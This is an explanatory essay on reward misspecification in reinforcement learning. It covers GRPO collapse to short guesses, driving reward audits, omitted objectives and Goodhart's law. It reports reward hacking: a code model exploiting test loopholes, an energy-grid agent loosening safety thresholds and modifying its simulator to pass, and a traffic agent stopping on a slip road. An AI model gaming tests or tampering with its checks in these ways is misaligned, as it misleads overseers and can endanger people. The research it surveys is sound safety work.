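- Satisfying one metric earns more than satisfying neither, and satisfying both earns at least as much as satisfying one.
- Both η and ρ are below 1.
- Each group has at least two answers.
- Training follows the average update exactly, without the luck of random sampling.

The starting probabilities don't matter, as long as none is zero. In the proof, a quick guess and a careful attempt get the same random draws, and the guess's reward is always at least as high and sometimes higher. A higher reward never lowers an answer's advantage within a group, so the guess has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

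The careful attempt can still become more likely for a while. Li and colleagues calculated one case with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from a 50% chance of the null action, 45% of the careful attempt and 5% of the quick guess. The chance of the careful attempt rose at first because both it and the guess were better than the null action. As the null action disappeared, the guess replaced the careful attempt, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. With other settings this can take a million updates, so a real training run may end before it reaches the theorem's final outcome.

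The reward causes the problem in this model. Li and colleagues showed that training also settles on the guess under exact policy gradient, which uses the true average reward of each action and involves no groups or division.

Whether that outcome is bad depends on how much the designer values each metric. If correctness is worth w_P to the designer and brevity is worth a smaller amount, w_A, the careful attempt is better when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the careful attempt is worth about 0.83 and the guess 0.19. A designer who valued both metrics equally would be satisfied with the guess.

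The easier metric can also be the important one. *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use software tools, weighting correctness and format equally. Correctness levelled off early, while format kept changing.

### What happened in the experiments

Li and colleagues then trained real language models. In the main experiments, the primary metric was whether the model answered hard maths problems correctly. One auxiliary metric rewarded answers under 200 tokens. Another rewarded negative final answers, imitating a flaw in an automatic grader, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem is correct.

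| Reward or method | Pass@4 with brevity | Average length in tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian rule | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Plain sum with Dr. GRPO | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 |
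| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except gating trained the model to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. MO-GRPO had fixed the Japanese translations but failed here. Putting two metrics on the same scale doesn't help when one of them is much easier to satisfy.

The plain sum was a faulty reward because it gave a higher score to the model that was worse at maths. On new problems, the model trained on the plain sum always gave short answers and was correct 20.7% of the time, for an average sum of 1.207. The gated model gave short answers 70.5% of the time and was correct 43.8% of the time, for an average sum of 1.143.

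With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the problem seems to lie in the optimiser instead. The model trained with these weights always gave short answers and was correct 20.0% of the time, so its average reward was 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1.000 = 0.280. On the same reward, the gated model would have scored about 0.465 and the correctness-only model about 0.473. Qwen3-4B could therefore have learned a policy with a much higher reward, but training did not find one.

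The minimum rule has the same problem. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, which made up 20.5% of answers from the model trained with it and 33.2% of answers from the gated model.

A Lagrangian rule changes a weight during training to meet a target. In this experiment, the target was for at least half the answers to be short, with no requirement on correctness. Once more than half the answers were short, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The model still ended with nine-token guesses. GRPO learns only from answers the model writes, so a model that has almost stopped writing long solutions has few to learn from.

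Programming tasks gave similar results. Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.593 when it was trained on correctness alone, but 0.350 when a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds was added to the correctness reward. When the limit was three milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the model mostly wrote programs that exited immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108. With gating instead of a plain sum, pass@4 was 0.595 with the 60-millisecond limit and 0.585 with the three-millisecond limit.

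Larger models were also affected. Qwen3-30B, with 30 billion parameters, answered 70.8% of the maths problems correctly after training on correctness alone. With the reward for negative answers added, its accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to 4.4%, so a check halfway through would have missed the problem. Adding the brevity reward did less damage, leaving the same model at 57.9%.

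### How a small weight disappears

Reducing the weight on the easy metric should make it less influential. Under GRPO, the division by the standard deviation can cancel that reduction.

In a group of eight wrong answers, two short and six long, a weight of 0.1 on brevity gives the short answers a score of 0.1 and the long ones 0. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so the short answers get an advantage of about 1.73. With a weight of 0.001, the average and standard deviation would both be a hundredth as large, and the advantage would still be about 1.73. When a group has no correct answer, any brevity weight above zero therefore produces the same advantage.

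Groups with no correct answer are common on hard problems. Suppose the model makes a careful attempt 10% of the time, the attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and a quick guess is never correct. About 78% of groups of eight answers then contain no correct one.

Li and colleagues calculated what happens when no answer can be both correct and short. Exact policy gradient leads to the careful attempt whenever the weight on brevity, divided by the weight on correctness, is less than ρ. With ρ = 0.2, any ratio below 0.2 is therefore low enough, but GRPO led to the quick guess at every ratio they tried, down to 0.001. On easier problems, where ρ was at least 0.75, GRPO led to the careful attempt at higher ratios than exact policy gradient did, as long as the brevity weight was smaller than the correctness weight. Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a weight that works on most of them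 may fail on the rest.

Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers worked in one experiment, where Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.616, nearly as high as with the correctness reward alone. With the same weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B reached only 0.040, and 99.9% of its final answers were negative. Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers with that model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it.

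### Gating the easy metric

Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the auxiliary metric only when the primary one is satisfied. With correctness as the primary metric, and both scores equal to 0 or 1, the reward is

correct × (1 + λ × short) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for brevity. With λ = 1, the value in the main experiments, a wrong answer gets 0 whether it is short or long, a correct long answer gets 0.5, and a correct short answer gets 1. In the worked example, the quick guess now averages 0.10 and the careful attempt 0.505.

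Gating corrects the reward and also removes the problem with small weights. A wrong short answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its reward can never be above the group's average, and dividing by the standard deviation can't make its advantage positive. In the group of eight wrong answers, every reward is 0 and the model doesn't change. By Li and colleagues' second theorem, the probability of the careful attempt approaches 1 for any positive λ, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. With gating, the model settled on the careful attempt after 395 updates, from the same starting point where the plain sum took 10,235 to settle on the quick guess.

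Gating still rewards brevity when the answer is correct. Qwen3-4B's answers were 44% shorter with gating than with a reward for correctness alone, but its pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. Gating doesn't penalise a short wrong answer more than a long one, and about 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers were short and wrong when it was trained with gating.

Li and colleagues automated the choice of primary metric. They briefly trained a copy of the model on each metric alone and picked the metric that changed the model's behaviour least. They reasoned that a metric with an easy shortcut would make the model behave strangely, such as by always giving the same answer. The method selected correctness in every experiment, but they caution that a small change in behaviour doesn't guarantee that a metric matches what the designer wants.

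### From language models to driving

Li and colleagues studied language models, so applying their findings to driving is an inference. Their theorems cover two metrics, each either satisfied or not. Li and colleagues designed the auxiliary rewards for the experiments, tested models of at most 30 billion parameters, and assumed that one metric clearly matters most.

Driving also differs from hard maths in that even a careless car avoids a collision on most trips. Suppose the primary metric is avoiding a collision and the auxiliary one is arriving on time. If the brisk car always arrives on time and crashes once in 100 trips, η is 0.99. For the cautious car to crash once in 10,000 trips, ρ must also be 0.99. The brisk car's lead on the plain sum is then only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The theorem still predicts that the brisk policy will eventually win, but with such a small lead, this could take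 far longer than any real training run. The brisk car had a much larger lead in the earlier example because the cautious car gave up a fifth of its route.

The closest evidence from driving concerns the optimiser. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to plan a car's path in simulation. The reward was already gated, so it was zero after a collision or a departure from the drivable area. Otherwise it was a weighted sum of comfort, progress, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time gap to possible collisions. All scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

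| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Speed compliance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 94.83 | 91.64 | 96.57 | 85.61 |
| GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 99.65 | 88.65 |
| GRPO with fixed scaling | 97.32 | 91.94 | 99.45 | 91.23 |

Standard GRPO made collision avoidance slightly worse even though a collision reduced the reward to zero. Tang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Nearly 80% of their groups contained no safety violation, so those groups varied only in metrics such as comfort.

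Two invented groups of four paths show the effect. In the first, no path ends in a crash, and the rewards are 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. The advantages run from −1.41 to 1.41, a range of 2.83. In the second, one path ends in a crash, and the rewards are 0, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The advantages run from −1.73 to 0.58, a range of 2.31, so a difference of 0.02 in comfort has a larger effect on training than a crash.

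Tang and colleagues replaced the division with a fixed constant for all groups, so that large differences in reward stayed large. Collision avoidance rose to 97.32 and the overall score rose too, both higher than with standard GRPO. Since the same reward could produce a better policy, the fault seems to lie in the optimiser. Gating alone may therefore not protect safety, because GRPO can magnify small differences among safe trips until they outweigh the crashes.

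Li and colleagues' method selects the metric that causes the least change as the primary one, which might not work for driving. A car trained only to avoid collisions could learn to stay parked, a large change from normal driving. In a related test, Tang and colleagues removed progress from the reward, and the progress score fell to 68.95 as the car became overcautious or stood still. The method might therefore not select safety, so the car's designers would do better to choose it as the primary metric themselves.

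## Safety objectives left out of the reward

Designers can make safety the primary metric only if the reward includes a safety metric. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe what can happen when it doesn't. A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. They argue that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the other aspects no weight, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage".

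The robot breaks the vase because going around it takes longer. It earns nothing extra for breaking it, so a vase in the corner would probably survive even though the robot is indifferent to it.

Suppose a car's reward includes progress but not the gap it leaves when overtaking cyclists. Waiting for enough room would take five seconds, so the car squeezes past. Even a small positive weight on the gap would make the car wait when the delay was short enough, but without one it will squeeze past to save as little as a tenth of a second.

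### Why rewards are incomplete

A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it. Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts, which also leave things out. Even a contract that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. The paper gives similar reasons for the gaps in both. People can't think of every contingency, and covering the ones they do think of takes time and money. Some contract terms are too hard to describe or verify, and engineers don't know how to implement some rewards. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they plan to revise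 the reward once they know more.

Courts and shared customs can often fill a gap in a contract. Most people would understand that the seller shouldn't deliver rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't say so. A trained agent has no such background unless its training supplied one, so a gap in its reward can matter even when a similar gap in a contract would be harmless.

### Teachers and builders

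Economists worked on this problem long before AI researchers did. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills that were tested.

In the model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. Suppose the employer can measure one task but not the other. If the employee doesn't mind risk and both tasks get some effort, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

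bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is how much effort on the unmeasured task is displaced by each extra unit on the measured one. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If each extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is −1, so paying nothing for test scores is better than paying anything. If test preparation made the other teaching easier, d would be negative and the best bonus would be larger than 3.

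Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition covers a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and a job with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk:

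- With no bonus, the builder doesn't care how those hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. The job has positive value.
- With a bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail costs the builder money, so all the hours go to speed. The job is worth nothing.
- With a penalty for speed, the builder spends no time on finishing promptly and works fewer hours in total, which is worse than the fixed wage.

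The argument depends on the builder doing some good work without a bonus. An agent that learns only from reward has no such tendency. Halving every weight to weaken its incentives wouldn't help, because the ranking of policies would stay the same. A closer equivalent of the fixed wage is a strong penalty, like the one in GRPO, for drifting from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably.

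Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A car's designers could similarly give emergency braking to a separate system that receives no reward for progress.

### Omitted and underweighted objectives

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computation, to divide among several qualities of its work. The reward covers only some of them. The agent behaves as if each quality had an effective weight of

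λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives its behaviour, as opposed to goals it already shares with the designer. An omitted quality has a reward weight of zero.

Suppose a car has three units of effort to divide among progress, comfort and the gap to cyclists. All three matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5, the result is:

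| | Progress | Comfort | Gap to cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effective weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual effort | 1.66 | 0.93 | 0.41 |

Comfort is underweighted and loses a little effort, while the gap is omitted from the reward and loses more than half of its effort. If the reward alone drove behaviour (λ = 1), the gap would get no effort. Wang and Huang prove that an omitted quality never gets more than its ideal effort if extra effort on each quality has diminishing returns.

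An underweighted quality can get too much effort even when effort is equally productive everywhere, although they also conclude that it always gets too little. If comfort had a reward weight of 0.8, it would get 1.18 units, more than its ideal share, because some of the effort taken away from the gap would go to comfort. Leaving one objective out of the reward can therefore hide a low weight on another.

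Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool adds one quality and every pair adds another, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 100 tools have 5,050. A designer who measures five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100 tools. This count treats every quality as equally important, though, and a single test of whether the whole task succeeded might catch many bad interactions.

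### What happens to omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a reward that depends on only some of the attributes.

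The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. That would increase the reward, so the state would not be final.

The theorem holds for any continuous reward that increases with every attribute it includes. Changing the weights, or replacing the weighted sum with another such reward, therefore can't protect an omitted attribute.

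Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The true value is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5.

Suppose the reward includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure, and that no attribute can fall below zero. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, it could follow this path:

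| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reward and the true total rise together at first, but then the total falls while the reward keeps rising. In the last stage, the system loses two points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of reward.

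Rewarding more attributes reduces the loss. The final total is 10 with one attribute in the reward, about 14.1 with two, about 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. An incomplete reward can be better than no optimisation. If all four attributes had started at 1, rewarding two of them would have raised the total from 4 to about 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually drives the true value below any chosen level, whichever attributes the reward includes, as long as it omits at least one. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the possible states with at least a given true value must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edges. The second is that an omitted attribute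 has a low enough minimum value.

A smaller example shows why the floor matters. Let the true value be a + b, let the reward be a alone, and let the resource limit be

eᵃ + eᵇ ≤ 2

where e is about 2.718. Both attributes start at zero. However far b falls, a can never rise above 0.69. If the floor for b is −10, the total ends at about −9.3, and if the floor is −1,000, it ends at about −999.3. Lowering b from −10 to −1,000 raises a by only about 0.00002, but the robot still does it because b isn't in the reward.

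If the limit were a + b ≤ 0 instead, the compactness condition would fail. A robot that wasted nothing would gain one unit of a for every unit of b it gave up, and the total would stay at zero. Large losses require a trade-off that gets worse the further the robot pushes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point to two common reasons for this: each additional unit of a rewarded attribute brings less benefit, and each takes more to produce.

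Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that every attribute competes for resources, which is not always true in driving. Leaving a wide gap to cyclists competes with progress because it takes time. Using headlights barely competes with anything unless the reward penalises energy use, in which case switching them off at night would raise the reward slightly. Some objectives even help each other, as when smooth driving leaves more time to react. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource limit rules it out.

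The model also assumes that the robot keeps optimising until it gets as close as possible to the highest reward. Real training often stops earlier, and in the content example, stopping when the reward reached 10 would have given the best possible result. But nobody could know to stop there without measuring diversity and well-being.

The assumption that a metric can fall very low is least realistic when the metric has a fixed range. The share of trips without a collision can't fall below zero, so the loss on that metric is limited, but at zero every trip has a collision. Li and colleagues showed that an objective can collapse during training even when it is included in the reward.

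### Limiting impact and revising the reward

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to stop the robot from changing the attributes left out of the reward. Any increase in a suitable reward is then a real improvement, but its size depends on the robot's spare resources. In the content example, the starting state already uses the whole budget, so holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves nothing to gain. If diversity and well-being had started at 6, revenue and engagement could have risen from 1 to about 3.7 each, raising the total of all four from 14 to about 19.5.

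It is hard to build a robot that leaves alone things its reward doesn't cover. Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing any change from the starting state, but a robot with this penalty would also try to stop changes caused by people or nature. Penalizing only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem. But doing nothing can be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, and it would be more dangerous for a car to stop steering on a motorway. They suggest comparing the robot's effects with those of a known safe policy instead.

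The other remedy is to revise the reward repeatedly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. In the content example, sensitivity is 1 / (2 × the attribute's level), so it is 0.5 for an attribute at 1 and about 0.07 for an attribute at 7. The designer should first reward revenue and engagement, which have the highest sensitivity, and stop or change the reward when all four attributes reach 5.

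Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that rewarding the most sensitive attributes improves the true value for a while if the robot is efficient, meaning it never lowers an omitted attribute without using the freed resources. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only plan guaranteed to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining both remedies works best, because the world approaches the best possible state if the designer keeps rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes while the robot holds the others fixed.

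All of this requires someone who can see the omitted attributes, judge their importance and change the reward before the robot has gone too far. That may be realistic if a designer forgot about cyclists, but less so if the reward omits their safety because nobody has found a good way to measure it.

### Badly measured objectives

A reward can also include the right objective but measure it badly. Suppose a car's designers use hard braking as a sign of danger and penalise it. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian then scores better than one that brakes hard and stops in time. Raising the penalty's weight makes the car more dangerous, though it would help if the objective were only underweighted, so the designers need a better metric.

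*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes this kind of fault with a simple formula:

reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The spurious feature raises the reward but has no real connection with quality. Suppose quality has a weight α of 0.6 and the spurious feature has a weight of 0.4. An option with a quality of 0.9 and a spurious score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.58, while one with a quality of 0.5 and a spurious score of 1 gets 0.70, so the worse option gets the higher reward. If the agent has only a few similar options, the mistake may never matter. An agent that searches through millions is more likely to find one with a very high spurious score.

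Omitted, underweighted and badly measured objectives are all cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Skalse and colleagues trace the law to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. These faults can overlap. For example, if a metric records the gap to cyclists accurately but only in daylight, the reward omits that objective at night.

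### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues ask when a faulty reward could lead an agent astray. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other. If no two policies have this property, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy can never make the true return worse.

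Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 each:

- If the proxy omits the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. Any set of rooms with a higher proxy score is at least as good in truth.
- If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable. Cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the other two are worth more.

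In this setting, leaving objectives out of the reward is safe only if all the omitted objectives together matter no more than any single objective in the reward. Omitted safety objectives will rarely meet this condition, because people usually care more about avoiding a fatal crash than about a smooth ride.

Equal weights can fail in the same way. A proxy that gives 1 for each clean room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives the kitchen 1 and the other two rooms 2.

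Omitting the kitchen from the proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random, because the proxy can then rank a worse policy higher. One policy might clean only the attic, on 60% of days, and average 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another might clean the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day, and average 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The problem remains when only near-optimal policies are considered. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

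Calling a reward hackable is a weak criticism, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it means only that the proxy and the true reward rank some two policies in opposite orders, and training may never encounter those policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition from *Correlated Proxies* as less strict. That definition compares results to a base policy and covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward. By this standard, a fall from 16 to 14.14 in the content example would count as a failure, but a rise from 4 to 14.14 would not, even though a complete reward could have reached 20.

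### Sudden failures in larger models

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents trained on faulty rewards behave as they become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, managing blood glucose and playing an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

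Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right objectives but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological fault uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A proxy with a fault of scope measures the right thing in only part of the world.

| Type of fault | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
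|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighted | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights caused less trouble than the other faults, which fits the idea that a low weight is usually safer than none. But nine proxies are too few to be conclusive, and Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight. Their categories also don't correspond exactly to omission. For example, they class a COVID proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, although it leaves an objective out.

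In one traffic experiment, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway among simulated human drivers. The true objective included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger models stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped car's passengers were stuck and the average commute got longer. The change came suddenly at a certain model size, so it was hard to predict from the results of smaller models.

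The traffic proxy that penalized lane changes too little failed, but another that penalized acceleration too little caused no problem. In the Atari game, a low weight on smooth movement did no harm as models grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues also tried a wrong objective that proved harmless. They rewarded the game's plane for surviving without shooting, and larger models flew better and also earned more points.

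Checking that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated would not have caught most of these failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs of each policy and found that it was usually positive even when reward hacking occurred. Only the motorway proxy had a negative correlation.

Whether the true reward fell sometimes depends on whose objective it represents. In the glucose task, larger models reduced patients' medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who cared most about cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. The larger models might still have been better for a patient who cared most about health.

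### Later evidence from language models

Language models can show the same rise and fall. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs. The reward was the share of tests passed, but the tests had three deliberate loopholes. One let the model return an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. The average score on these tests rose to 0.86. The average score on a complete set of tests, which the model never saw, peaked at 0.49 after about 100 training steps and then fell to 0.12.

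In the same experiment, when Beigi and colleagues closed some of the loopholes, the model began exploiting the others. It stopped cheating when they based the reward on the complete tests, but quickly resumed when they switched back to the faulty ones. Correcting a reward may therefore change what an agent does without removing what it has learned about exploiting the old one.

Further optimisation of a proxy reward can raise or lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As the number of answers increased, the true reward often rose and then fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. In a few cases, it fell or stayed flat and then rose suddenly once there were many answers to choose from. A falling true reward may therefore recover, but counting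 on that would be reckless when the omitted objective is safety.

### How much information a safe reward needs

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesises that reward hacking results from compressing a rich set of goals into a simple signal, because strong optimisation then exploits whatever the signal leaves out.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result about rewards that depend only on outcomes. Its example is an agent that runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown. The agent loosens the safety thresholds, which reduces shutdowns, and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

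Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the designer's true preferences that a safe reward must contain:

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. D measures how far the designer's safety threshold, v, is above q, roughly the value that would result from optimising an arbitrary reward:

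D = v log₂(v / q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − q))

If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3 and the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, which is only about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement could be far too large to meet, because describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives in case some prove impossible. The conclusion depends heavily on those estimates.

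It also depends on how well preferences generalise. The main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain very large. People seem to generalise much further. For example, someone who knows that hitting one cyclist is bad doesn't need to be told the same about every other cyclist.

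Another reason the result fits driving poorly is that Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where random behaviour is useless but harmless, such as a robot that falls over and lies there. In driving, incompetence is dangerous too, because a car that steers at random on a motorway can crash.

Their result on limited optimisation is closer to the designer's problem. They prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only weakly and stays close to a baseline policy. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof assumes only that some policies that look equally good in advance are better than others. It shows that a suitable reward and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them. In the content example, the right level was a reward of 10, which the designer could recognise only by checking the diversity and well-being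 that the reward left out.

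## What published driving rewards accept

The brisk and cautious cars are invented, but driving researchers publish their rewards, so anyone can calculate how much crashing those rewards accept. W. Bradley Knox and four colleagues did this in 2021 in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, an audit of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They searched the leading robotics and machine learning venues for every such paper, added some from specialist driving venues, and chose 10, published between 2017 and 2020, for close study. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a trip, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details from the authors.

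The audit uses eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four points to a fault in the reward:

- The reward pays for a style of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and nothing guarantees that this leaves the best policy unchanged.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order from almost everyone.
- It accepts more risk than people do.
- Trained agents find a loophole, such as driving in circles to collect the same reward for progress repeatedly.

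The other four are only warnings: an omitted objective, two metrics that count the same result, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded a style of driving. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. Nine of the 10 rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. (In the tenth paper's simulated task, collisions seemed to be impossible.)

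| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving (2018) | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersections (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Highway driving (2019) | 0 | 673.9 | 1,357.9 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving in crowds (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |
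| Two-level planner (2020) | −3,711 | 174.8 | 549.6 |
| Urban driving (2020) | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |

Only the intersection and LeTS-Drive rewards rank the parked car above the crash. (The audit's appendix prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which fits the rest of the audit's calculation.)

The CARLA reward barely penalizes crashes. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage, so 0.02 millimetres of progress offsets the penalty. Moving completely out of the lane deducts 2 points, which is equivalent to two metres of progress.

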